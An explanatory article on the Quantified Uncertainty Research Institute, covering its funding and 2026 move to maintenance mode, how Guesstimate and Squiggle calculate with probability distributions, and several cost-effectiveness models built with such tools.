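# The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI): Guesstimate, Squiggle, Metaforecast and Ozzie Gooen's work on AI-assisted reasoning

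## What is QURI, who funded it, and why did its research stop?

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a small American nonprofit that built, and still hosts, software for estimating uncertain quantities. Ozzie Gooen, a programmer and researcher, founded it in 2019. Its two main tools are Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold a range of values instead of one number, and Squiggle, a small programming language for the same sort of calculation. Gooen meant them mainly for researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He also meant them for the overlapping rationalist community, whose members care about reasoning well and gather on the web forum LessWrong.

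QURI no longer does research. In June 2026, Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) that QURI would keep its main tools running but build nothing new, and that he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. The organisation now has no full-time staff.

### Estimates with the uncertainty left in

Gooen's work grew out of a complaint that ordinary estimates, given as a single number, don't show how unsure the estimator is. When he launched Guesstimate, he used the example of estimating the number of piano tuners in Boston. You could guess that the city has 12,000 pianos, that each is tuned 0.7 times a year on average, and that one tuner does 800 tunings a year, which gives about 10 tuners. Rough estimates like this, made by breaking a quantity into factors that are easier to guess, are called Fermi estimates, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

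Each of those three inputs is uncertain, though. A probability distribution describes which values a quantity might take and how likely each one is, instead of giving a single guess. Few people can draw a distribution from scratch, so estimators usually give a 90% interval, a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Suppose someone's intervals are 5,000 to 30,000 pianos, 0.3 to 1.5 tunings per piano a year, and 500 to 1,200 tunings per tuner a year. If the three inputs are independent and each has a lognormal distribution (positive values only, with a long tail of high ones), the 90% interval for the number of tuners is roughly 3 to 38. The first answer of 10 is within that range but gives no indication of how wide it is.

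This matters to someone choosing between charities based on a cost-effectiveness estimate (an estimate of how much good a given sum of money does) when half the inputs are guesses. It matters more under longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because the quantities longtermists care about, such as the chance of a catastrophe this century, mostly have no track record.

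The Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* page describes QURI as a nonprofit for advancing forecasting and epistemics to improve humanity's long-term future. "Epistemics" is the community's word for how well people and institutions form beliefs. QURI's donation page, *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, argues that humanity's success over the next few hundred years depends heavily on how well it coordinates and makes decisions, so society could better withstand many kinds of trouble if important governments and philanthropic bodies became much more effective. The same page says that QURI favoured technologies that could scale up greatly within 5 to 30 years.

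### From Guesstimate to QURI

Gooen released Guesstimate as a public beta at the end of 2015, about four months after he quit his job to build it. The mathematics it used was old, but he objected to the existing software, which was mostly expensive Excel plug-ins and statistical packages that took a long time to learn and made models awkward to share. Guesstimate was free and open source, and it ran in a browser.

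In 2017 Gooen joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-run prospects. By early 2019 he was working on Foretold, a forecasting platform where people could enter whole probability distributions, and was looking for money to hire a software engineer. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, recommended $70,000 for this. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) quotes his application, in which he wrote that his main goal was to advance "predictive reasoning systems" for the purposes most useful to effective altruism. He also had a project called Ken, which was to let organisations keep their own private, structured databases of facts. He said he didn't know which parts of the work would prove most important, but expected a few to emerge after a period of experiment. At first he planned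 to judge success by user activity, upvotes on LessWrong and feedback from researchers, with more formal evaluation later.

QURI became a legal entity the same year, as a 501(c)(3) charity in Berkeley, California, so donations to it are tax-deductible in the United States. It stayed small. In his announcement, Gooen names two other full-time employees: Nuño Sempere, who did research for a few years, and then Slava Matyukhin, the software engineer on Squiggle. QURI tried to expand at least once, advertising for a product manager in September 2022, according to the page *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* in an archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten. By the last year before the announcement, Gooen was doing most of the work himself.

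From 2023 QURI had a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with roots in the same movement. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts donations for a smaller project and handles much of its legal and financial administration. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant records reflect the change, listing QURI itself as the receiving charity in 2020 and 2022 and Rethink Priorities in 2024.

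In about seven years, this very small staff produced Foretold, Squiggle, Squiggle Hub (a website for writing and sharing Squiggle models) and RoastMyPost (an AI tool that criticises drafts). They also maintained Guesstimate and wrote more than 90 posts for the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. They spent some of their time consulting for other organisations in the movement, which is less publicly visible.

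### Who paid for it

The most widely circulated figures for QURI's funding come from the EA Forum topic page *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, which lists over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund. These totals are correct as of June 2022, and the page was last edited that November. The totals exclude earlier grants to Gooen personally and all later funding.

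The Survival and Flourishing Fund was QURI's largest funder among those with published amounts. It organises grant applications and advises a few wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which to fund. Of the 2020 money, $120,000 came from the fund's account, $60,000 from Tallinn and $20,000 from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, according to the fund's table of recommendations. The Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A much smaller sum came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks, according to Cause IQ, a data service on American nonprofits.

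| Funder | Date | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | a few months before April 2019 | $20,000 | Gooen |
| Long-Term Future Fund | April 2019 | $70,000 | Gooen, to hire an engineer for Foretold |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | first half of 2020 | $200,000 | QURI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | first half of 2022 | $461,000 | QURI |
| FTX Future Fund | by June 2022 | $200,000 | QURI |
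| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | by July 2022 | $7,498 | QURI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $62,000 | QURI, through Rethink Priorities |

These come to about $1.02 million. The true total is higher, because Gooen also thanks Coefficient Giving (a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the Foresight Institute and several independent donors, without saying how much any of them gave. Nearly two-thirds of the itemised money arrived in the first half of 2022. FTX collapsed that November, which ended the Future Fund. The next grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund came two years later and was less than a seventh of the previous one. QURI does not appear in that fund's 2025 or 2026 rounds.

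Funders and recipients in this field often knew each other. Andrew Critch, who established the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support, has sat on QURI's board, though the fund leaves its recommendations to a regularly changing group of independent assessors. In 2021 Gooen served as a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for his early work. These ties make the grants weak evidence of what a complete outsider would have thought of QURI, but they don't show that any grant was undeserved.

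### The June 2026 announcement

Gooen's explanation for stopping is short. He had recently felt "particularly constrained by compute budgets", compute being the processing power that AI work consumes, and he had become more concerned about short timelines, the prospect that AI systems far more capable than today's are only a few years off. Google DeepMind then offered him a job. After a lot of deliberation he decided that taking it had a higher expected value than continuing QURI. (Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so he was describing his own career in the terms his software was built for.)

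Of these reasons, short timelines probably weakened the case for QURI itself the most. QURI hoped its tools would spread through governments and foundations over 5 to 30 years. If the most important decisions fall within the next few years, much of the benefit would come too late. Gooen does not make this argument explicitly, and he says he remains excited about nonprofit work on epistemics. But someone who strongly believes in short timelines would probably have to change the original plan substantially.

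Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will stay online. QURI will pay for hosting, apply security updates and review outside contributions on a best-effort basis, but it plans no major changes. Foretold and Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts from many platforms, will close. Neither had worked for some time before the announcement. Gooen remains president of the board, and a couple of part-time contractors are staying on. He might return full-time one day but considers it unlikely.

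QURI has enough committed funding to cover servers, software upkeep, bookkeeping and legal costs for at least four years, and Gooen expects those costs to fall. So it did not go broke in the ordinary sense, but keeping a website up is much cheaper than paying a researcher or an engineer, and the reserve is little evidence of whether QURI could have kept raising money for salaries.

### Scarce funders, and the company that never was

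One reader of the announcement offered to take QURI over and estimated that this would take about $1 million over two years. Gooen was friendly but doubtful. He replied that there was not much to take over, since QURI had no staff, little intellectual property, "a simple brand" and a niche community that knew its history. He was also unsure that anyone could raise the money. QURI had mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year, and raising even that was "definitely not trivial", because most funders in effective altruism now concentrate on fields such as technical AI safety and biological risk. Two funders had taken a real interest in QURI's kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving's forecasting programme, but "both closed fairly quickly".

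The second of these closures came only months before QURI's own. Open Philanthropy had made forecasting an independent cause area in 2024. After renaming itself Coefficient Giving, it invited applications for AI tools that support forecasting and sound reasoning, planning to give out $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. QURI was an obvious fit. The *Request for Proposals* mentions SquiggleAI, QURI's program for generating estimation models with a language model, as existing work in one of the areas the funder wanted to support. Applications closed in early February 2026. On February 25 the funder added a note that it was winding down the forecasting fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. By March 30 the fund was no longer active, though Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other programmes. Gooen does not mention in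 his post whether QURI had applied.

Gooen's picture of the funding climate is broadly right, but some forecasting groups could evidently still find money. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists grants of $70,000 each to Gooen and to Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $750,000 for Metaculus and $170,000 for Sage Future, which makes forecasting tools. It recommended another $298,000 for Sage Future in 2026. Its table lists only successful applicants, so it doesn't show whether assessors turned QURI down or QURI never applied. My guess is that software for building estimates was harder to raise money for than a platform with a large public and a scoreboard, but the record doesn't establish that.

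The same reader asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle had not worked out as a business, a question Gooen says he has heard many times. He answered that the market was small, and that reaching a large one would probably have meant turning the tools into something else. He might have been more tempted if a startup had looked very easy, ideally with co-founders to handle the business side. But his main goal was to help effective altruist and rationalist researchers, and he suspected that focusing on commercial customers would have hurt that. He was also much more motivated to work with altruists and nonprofits than to chase contracts with large companies.

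He also doubts that Squiggle's "value proposition" is now strong enough for a large company, since much more powerful language models have changed the trade-offs around decision tools. The same doubt applies to non-commercial use. A researcher at a charity has access to the same models, and if a model can produce a decent estimate on request, a specialised tool has to offer something more, even if it is free.

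## How do Guesstimate and Squiggle calculate with uncertain numbers?

Guesstimate and Squiggle both mainly use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to show how the results are distributed. The method is easier to follow in Guesstimate.

A Guesstimate model is a grid of named cells, connected by formulas. As Guesstimate's *Introduction* explains, a cell can hold a range of the form "X to Y" or a list of data, such as the answers you got from asking some piano tuners how many pianos they look after. For a range, Guesstimate sets up a probability distribution with that range as its 90% interval and draws about 5,000 random values, or samples, from it. A formula cell gets 5,000 samples too. Its first sample comes from the first sample of every cell in the formula, its second from the second samples, and so on. For Boston's piano tuners, three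 of the 5,000 rows might look like this:

| Pianos | Tunings per piano a year | Tunings per tuner a year | Tuners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 700 | 11.6 |
| 21,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 14,000 | 1.3 | 600 | 30.3 |

The 5th and 95th percentiles of the last column give the 90% interval for the number of tuners. This method doesn't require deriving an equation for the shape of the answer, and most models don't have a neat one. In his launch post, *Guesstimate*, Gooen noted that the program simulated even easy cases that have an exact answer, such as adding two normal distributions (bell curves), because that was simpler to build.

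The sampling happens in the user's browser. Gooen and his Guesstimate co-founder, Matthew McDermott, also tried running it on a server. Gooen recalls in *Squiggle* (2020), a technical history of the project, that delays of 40 to 200 milliseconds were enough to hurt the experience, because people like to see the result change as they type.

### Why Gooen moved to a programming language

Squiggle began as a fix for a problem with Foretold, Gooen's forecasting platform. To score a forecast given as a distribution, you need to know how high the curve is at the actual value. Guesstimate produced a bumpy histogram from random samples, so luck would have affected people's scores, especially in long tails. Gooen tried to smooth the samples into curves but couldn't get it to work well.

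He and a few helpers then wrote an editor that calculated curves directly where it could and used sampling where it couldn't. To control when the editor used each method, they had to write their own interpreter, a program that reads and runs code. Adding variables and functions then took little extra work.

Functions became the main reason to continue work on Squiggle. In *Squiggle Overview (2020)*, Gooen argued that a function that returns a distribution is much more useful than a single distribution, because it covers many related questions. For example, he modelled Tesla's share price over the next ten years as today's price multiplied by `(0.97 to 1.08)^t`, where `t` is the number of years. At ten years this gives a 90% interval of about 0.74 to 2.16 times today's price. A forecaster could submit the function itself as a prediction, and a platform could score it at any date. Gooen also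 imagined a single function that predicted the market value of any company at any time up to 2050.

Guesstimate works well for small models but can break down on large ones, which was another reason to build Squiggle. Squiggle models are plain text, so they can also go on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and review code. A colleague can then see which line changed and suggest a correction. Gooen chose JavaScript as Squiggle's base because JavaScript runs in any browser. Python had much better libraries for probability, but he expected it to be awkward to run inside web pages for at least another 5 to 15 years.

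### What "5 to 50" means

In Squiggle, the expression `a to b` stands for a lognormal distribution with `a` as its 5th percentile and `b` as its 95th. The logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so Squiggle has to find that curve's centre, μ, and its standard deviation, σ:

μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2

σ = (ln b − ln a) / 3.29

The 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve. For `5 to 50`, μ is 2.76 and σ is 0.70. *Simple Squiggle* (Sempere, 2022), a small program for checking some of Squiggle's results, gives the same values.

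The median of a lognormal distribution is e^μ, which is also the square root of a × b. For `5 to 50` that is about 15.8. The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about 20.2, which is higher than the median because of the long tail of high values. Both are below 27.5, the midpoint of the range, so someone who types `5 to 50` with 27.5 as their best guess has entered a distribution that doesn't match their belief.

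The lognormal shape suits quantities that people know only to within some multiple, such as costs or populations. It can't represent a quantity that might be zero or negative, and `to` rejects such values, according to Squiggle's *Dist* reference page. QURI's introductory example from 2022 included a yearly population growth rate of `-0.01 to 0.05`, which Squiggle would no longer accept. For a range like that, a modeller now has to ask for a normal distribution explicitly. Since May 2023 people have also been able to give the 10th and 90th percentiles, or the 25th and 75th, which several users had requested, according to *Squiggle 0.7.0*.

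### The piano tuners of New York

QURI's 2022 example estimates the number of piano tuners in New York City. Reduced to its essentials, it looks like this:

```
population = 8.1M to 8.4M
pianosPerPerson = 0.002 to 0.01
pianosPerTuner = 2k to 50k
population * pianosPerPerson / pianosPerTuner
```

You can work this one out exactly, without sampling, because multiplying or dividing independent lognormal distributions gives another lognormal. Multiplying adds the μ values, dividing subtracts them, and both add the squares of the σ values. Here the three σ values are 0.011, 0.489 and 0.978, which combine to 1.094. The median is about 3.7 tuners, the mean is about 6.7, and the 90% interval is about 0.6 to 22.

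Combining the extreme inputs by hand gives a much wider range than the 90% interval of 0.6 to 22 tuners. The low ends of population and piano ownership with the high end of pianos per tuner give 0.3 tuners, and the opposite ends give 42. These results require all three inputs to push the answer strongly in the same direction. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three fall beyond the ends that favour a high answer is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Usually an input that raises the answer is partly offset by another that lowers it or has little effect. In this model, the range from 0.3 to 42 covers about 97% of the probability.

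Using the average of each input is also a mistake. The mean of `2k to 50k` is about 16,100 pianos per tuner, and putting the three means into the formula gives 2.6 tuners, less than half of the true mean of 6.7. The result is too low because the formula divides by an uncertain number. Samples with very few pianos per tuner produce very large answers, and averaging the inputs first leaves those answers out. Cost-effectiveness estimates routinely divide by uncertain numbers, so this is probably the best practical argument for tools like these.

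The exact method also shows where the uncertainty comes from. Pianos per tuner accounts for 80% of the variance of the estimate's logarithm, and population for about 0.01%. Asking a few tuners how many pianos they serve would therefore improve the estimate more than finding a better population figure.

QURI's range for pianos per tuner is probably wrong. The single-number estimate for Boston, with 12,000 pianos and about 10 tuners, implies roughly 1,200 pianos per tuner, well below the bottom of that range. It also gives Boston more tuners than the New York model's median, so the model's answer is implausible even though its arithmetic is correct. QURI meant the example only to show how the language works, and according to a comment in its code, this range was adjusted to make the graphs clearer.

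### Three ways to store a distribution

Squiggle can store a distribution in three formats, which *Three Formats of Distributions* (Gooen, 2022) compares in detail. The symbolic format is the equation itself, such as "normal, mean 5, standard deviation 2". A point set, which Gooen calls the graph format, is a list of coordinates along the curve, like the data behind a line graph. A sample set is a list of random draws from the distribution, as in Guesstimate.

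| Format | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Exact, very fast, tiny to store | Few calculations have an exact solution |
| Point set | Smooth; good for plotting, scoring and cutting off part of a curve | Most arithmetic is slow or impossible; loses the far tails |
| Sample set | Works for nearly any calculation; keeps links between quantities | Slower and noisy, especially in the tails |

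Squiggle's symbolic format handles only a narrow range of calculations. Multiplying two lognormal distributions gives another lognormal, but their sum has no simple equation, so Squiggle has to sample. Sampling adds noticeable noise. Squiggle uses 1,000 samples by default, and at that size the estimated mean for the number of piano tuners in New York could easily be off by half a tuner. With a million samples, the error would be around a hundredth of a tuner.

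Squiggle switches between formats when a calculation needs it, and loses some information each time. It turns samples into a curve using kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each sample and adds the bumps together. This works poorly for distributions with several peaks or a very long tail, though Squiggle reduces the tail problem by smoothing on a logarithmic scale. Point sets assign zero probability to values beyond their last point, so a forecaster's logarithmic score is infinitely bad if the true value lands there.

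In 2020 Gooen was pleased that Squiggle's curves were smoother than Guesstimate's, because Squiggle avoided sampling where it could. Today Squiggle creates sample sets by default, and users have to request the symbolic format. Sampling can make the curves less smooth, but sample sets have a large advantage in models longer than a few lines.

Suppose `x` is `5 to 50` and a model divides `x` by `x`. With sample sets, the answer is exactly 1, as it should be, because Squiggle divides the first sample by itself, then the second by itself, and so on. The exact rule for dividing lognormals assumes that the two quantities are independent, and would give a 90% interval of about 0.2 to 5.1. The same issue arises in the common case of comparing two charities whose estimates both depend on, say, the same malaria death rate. If each position in the list of samples represents one possible world, both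 estimates use the same death rate in that world, and the comparison is correct. Gooen listed this as an advantage of samples in 2022, adding that he believed it but wasn't sure.

Cutting off the ends of a sample set can also break the link without warning. Squiggle discards the samples outside the limits and refills the list at random from the remaining ones. The positions no longer match those in the original set, so Squiggle compares the two sets as if they were unrelated.

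### What the tools leave out

Squiggle assumes that two separately entered ranges are independent. In the New York model, a city with more pianos per person is therefore no more likely to have tuners who each look after more pianos. If the two quantities always rose and fell together, the 90% interval would shrink to about 1.7 to 8.2 tuners. If one always fell as the other rose, it would widen to about 0.3 to 41, almost the same as combining the extremes by hand. Neither case is realistic, but the independence assumption evidently matters as much as many of the inputs.

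A modeller can link two quantities by making both depend on a third. Setting a specific correlation between them directly, such as 0.6, is harder, and QURI listed this as an unsolved design problem in August 2023. Squigglepy, a Python package from Rethink Priorities with functions like Squiggle's, could already do it by reordering the samples until they had roughly the right correlation.

Squiggle also can't use data to update a distribution. If you survey 1,000 New Yorkers and find that nine have pianos, you have to revise your earlier estimate elsewhere and type in the new range. Stan and PyMC, two widely used probabilistic programming systems, are designed largely for this kind of revision, which is called Bayesian updating. You describe how the data depend on unknown quantities and supply the data, and the software searches for the values that fit both the evidence and your starting beliefs.

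Squiggle can combine two estimates of the same quantity by multiplying the heights of their curves at each point. *Squiggle Overview (2020)* describes this as equivalent to a Bayesian update on independent evidence. If one source gives a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and another gives 14 with a standard deviation of 3, the combined curve has a mean of about 12.6 and a standard deviation of 2.4. This method can't infer a model's twenty unknowns from a table of survey answers.

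Squiggle is also much slower than Stan or PyMC on large models, although version 0.5 made typical code run about twice as fast, according to Squiggle's *Changelog*. It is faster on small models because it starts almost immediately. In 2022 Gooen put its start-up time at under a tenth of a second, compared with ten seconds or more for many probabilistic programming systems. He suggested doing heavy computation in other software and importing the results into Squiggle as a table or a simple function.

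When Squiggle first opened to the public, one prospective user asked whether its niche was too small, since Guesstimate handles simple models and Stan or PyMC handles complicated ones. Gooen answered that Squiggle was for intuitive personal estimates, and that it was easier to learn and easier for other people to check. I find that convincing for the models QURI had in mind. An estimate of a grant's value often has dozens of inputs and almost no data, so Stan's main strength, fitting models to data, would go unused, and a spreadsheet of that size is hard to review. But it restricts Squiggle to the few people who are willing to write code and have little data to analyse.

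### Squiggle Hub and the last versions

QURI launched Squiggle Hub, a free website for hosting Squiggle models, in August 2023 because Squiggle had lacked a proper place for finished models during its first year as a public tool. The site has a code editor on the left and shows the resulting graphs and tables on the right. It keeps every saved revision of a model. QURI described it as a middle path between spreadsheets and full programming environments.

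The more ambitious idea was that models would build on each other. One person might publish estimates of the value of different kinds of charity work, and another might import them into a model for choosing donations, which would update whenever the first person revised a figure. At launch, users could only copy and paste code from each other's models. Experimental imports arrived that November with version 0.8.6, according to the release list in QURI's newsletter, The QURI Medley. The list also dates private models to two weeks after the launch and version 0.9.2 to January 2024.

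The last major version, 0.10, came out in January 2025. In 2022, QURI had expected to reach version 1.0 within 3 to 20 months, but it never did. Version 0.10 moved calculations to a background process by default, so that a slow model wouldn't freeze the page, and rewrote the code that manages projects with several models. It also added two kinds of checks that run before the model does. One of them, type inference, works out whether each value is a number, a distribution, text or something else, and can catch a line that uses one type where only another makes sense.

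Unit annotations let a modeller label a variable with its unit, such as dollars or people. Squiggle then tracks the units through the formulas, multiplying and cancelling them. In the New York model, people times pianos per person gives pianos, and dividing by pianos per tuner gives tuners. If someone multiplied in the last step by mistake, the result would be in pianos squared per tuner, and Squiggle could report the error. Such mistakes are easy to make in a long model and hard to spot in a graph. The check can't detect a bad guess with the right units, such as 2,000 to 50,000 pianos per tuner.

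## What have the tools been used to estimate, and how far can the results be trusted?

GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, publishes its cost-effectiveness analyses as spreadsheets of single numbers. In 2022 Sam Nolan, who worked on Squiggle at QURI, rebuilt its analysis of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households unconditional cash, as an interactive notebook with ranges in place of the numbers. The analysis was GiveWell's simplest model, and GiveWell used GiveDirectly as the benchmark for its other charities. For example, it rated the Against Malaria Foundation at 7.1 to 15.4 times as cost-effective.

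### The cost of doubling someone's consumption

The model estimates how much GiveDirectly must spend to double one person's consumption for a year from a baseline of about $286. Nolan mostly kept GiveWell's formulas. Where he had enough data on an input, he used Bayesian updating to get a distribution. Otherwise he guessed, with help from an experienced forecaster. For example, he entered `0.75 to 0.9` for the share of spending that reaches recipients.

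The estimated mean cost was $469, with a 95% interval of $131 to $1,185. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the 90% interval is about $156 to $993. Nolan considered the uncertainty very low for a charity, though the top of his interval is nine times the bottom. He thought most of the uncertainty probably came from the guesses.

As with the piano tuners, dividing by the mean gives too low an answer. Dividing $1,000 by the mean of $469 gives 2.1 doublings, but the average across the distribution is nearly 3.

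Nolan also found an inconsistency. GiveWell counted every doubling of consumption as equally valuable, but based its discount rate for future benefits on the assumption that a second doubling is worth less than the first, so that two in a row are worth only 1.66 times as much as one. GiveDirectly's transfers usually raise consumption by less than a doubling, so applying this assumption throughout makes them look better. A 30% rise, for instance, counts as 0.43 of a doubling instead of 0.38. The change cut the mean cost by 11%, to $416.

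Readers soon found weaknesses in Nolan's version. One objected that the figure for how quickly money loses value came from British data, which might not apply in Kenya or Malawi. Nolan agreed that it could easily be different and said he hadn't given it a range. Another pointed out that GiveWell had already dealt with the issue behind one of his adjustments, and he promised to remove the adjustment. This feedback probably improved the model more than the ranges did.

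The first version took about 40 hours. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao then spent about 300 hours on a larger project covering several of GiveWell's analyses, and entered it in a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work.

### Comparing nine AI safety grants

Estimates of GiveDirectly's impact can draw on trials and household surveys. There is much less evidence on AI safety grants, and Sempere (2022) tested whether knowledgeable people could value them anyway in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. He asked six researchers, including Gooen, to compare nine grants with each other. The researchers were all friends or colleagues whose judgement he trusted.

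They started with two methods, both using Squiggle to interpret the ranges. In the first, participants viewed pairs of grants in an app and estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and guessed again.

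To Sempere's surprise, a person's two ranges for the same grant, one from each method, often didn't overlap. Across five of the grants, this happened in 9 of 25 cases, or 36%. Two ranges that both contain the true value must overlap, so if each range has a 90% chance of containing it, at most 20% of pairs should not overlap. Twenty-five pairs from five people is a small sample, but it suggests that the ranges were too narrow, as Sempere also thought. He suspected that some participants had estimated a grant's expected value instead of its actual value, because his instructions weren't clear on this.

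After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed. On a scale where all nine grants together were worth roughly 100, one participant valued a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI at 48 to 90 and another at −16 to 54, but all six ranges overlapped. Sempere treated the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, since people may converge because they have learned something or because of social pressure. He suggested having a separate group make its own estimates as a check.

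Many participants attributed most of the total value to a single grant. Before the discussion, one of them attributed 71% of the value to the Oxford grant, which accounted for less than 11% of the money. If value is that concentrated, finding the best grant matters far more than ranking the others correctly.

The exercise took an estimated 20 to 40 hours in total. Sempere calculated that evaluating every grant in effective altruism this way might take between one person working half-time and two working full-time. For important decisions, though, he recommended modelling, step by step, how a grant would lead to its benefits.

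### A long tail can supply most of the answer

For example, Sempere sketched a model of GovAI, the Oxford group that received the grant. It multiplies the chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) before 2030, the chance that this happens in Britain, the chance that DeepMind is the developer, and the amount by which GovAI improves the odds of a good outcome. He first guessed an improvement of 5 percentage points, then changed this to a range of 0.1 to 10 points when he rewrote the model in Squiggle.

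The median of that range is 1 point, but the mean is about 2.6, and about three-quarters of the probability lies below the mean. Nearly 40% of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution, where GovAI improves the odds by more than 10 points. If Sempere had typed 20 instead of 10 as the upper end, the mean would have risen to about 4.4 points. Few people could say with confidence which upper end is right, yet a funder using the mean would value GovAI 70% more highly with 20 than with 10.

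Uncertainty can therefore make a project look better. A range of 0.5 to 2 points has the same median of 1 but a mean of only 1.1. Someone who is less sure and widens the range to 0.1 to 10 more than doubles the expected benefit. This is mathematically correct if they believe the wider range, but people often widen a range just to be cautious, without noticing that this also raises the mean.

### Research years for $35 each

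The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned a more elaborate set of models to compare programmes that draw people into AI safety research. The models' creators, who wrote them in Python, thanked QURI staff for early help and Peter Wildeford for creating squigglepy.

The unit is a quality-adjusted research year, meaning a year of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the model multiplies research time by factors such as ability and the relevance of the topic, then adds up the results over 60 years. The benefit is the difference between the totals with and without the programme. If a $100,000 programme made 100 researchers' work more relevant by 0.01 on this scale for 60 years, it would add 0.6 research years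 per researcher, or 60 in total, which is 600 per $1 million.

These are some of the results from *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and its companion, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
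| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize contest on detecting hidden flaws in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One very able scientist, funded for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Atlas Fellowship for younger students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event is estimated to cost about $35 per research year, which is hard to believe. A reader who ran the code calculated that one party would have to lead each attendee to contribute about half a research year, and couldn't find a justification for this. A reader of the student estimates couldn't find the tenfold difference in ability described in the text in the public code.

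Some of the assumptions are also very contentious. The model counts one professor as ten scientists. It treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, so one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later AI systems will be better to study, would trade a research year today for only 0.23 of one eight years from now. The modellers acknowledged that choosing between two plausible views of how relevant different research topics are could change the final impact more than a thousandfold.

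The code simulates probability distributions, but the main results are single expected values, as in the table. Someone who sees only those values can't tell that a programme's figure could be out by a factor of a thousand. Gooen set out to fix this problem, but using his kind of software didn't prevent it.

### When the inputs are wrong together

David Denkenberger has used Guesstimate to argue that the world should prepare for disasters that block sunlight, such as a nuclear winter. He proposes developing foods that don't depend much on sunlight, such as mushrooms or bacteria that feed on natural gas. In *Cost-effectiveness of foods for global catastrophes* (2018), he updated a Guesstimate model that compares this work with AI safety. He and his colleagues later published a similar simulation in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022). One version,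 based partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, gave about 84% confidence that the 100 millionth dollar spent on such foods would do more good than money spent on AI safety.

*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a related analysis by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, covers disasters that disable electricity and industry. They tested how far the inputs would have to change before AI safety became more cost-effective than preparing for these disasters. In one version they had to move four inputs to the pessimistic 5th percentile at the same time, and in the other, seven. They concluded that the case for spending a significant amount on preparation now was quite robust, although they still thought AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total.

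If the four inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are that bad is 1 in 160,000. But the inputs were chosen by the same few people, some of whom work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes this kind of preparation. Someone who is too optimistic about how well governments would use a plan is probably too optimistic about other parts of it. The test is much less reassuring if the errors come from a shared outlook.

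Shared errors also widen the range of possible answers. Suppose a model multiplies four inputs, each with a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom. If the inputs are independent, the top of the answer's interval is 100 times the bottom. If the logarithms of every pair of inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the top is about 1,450 times the bottom. A modeller who only types the four ranges into Guesstimate or Squiggle gets the interval for independent inputs, which is much narrower.

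### Should anyone take the averages literally?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, objected to this style of reasoning years before Guesstimate existed. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argued that people should treat a rough estimate as only one piece of evidence and combine it with what they already know about how much good such projects usually do. Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews don't tell you much.

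His mathematical version starts with a bell curve for the value of projects in general, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular project is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. The best guess after combining the two is:

adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 becomes 5 if s is 1, but about 0.1 if s is 10. If the error is as large as the claim, the adjusted value is X / (1 + X²), which falls as X grows beyond 1. So an enormous claim with almost no evidence deserves less weight than a modest one. Karnofsky used this reasoning to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens so much harm that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

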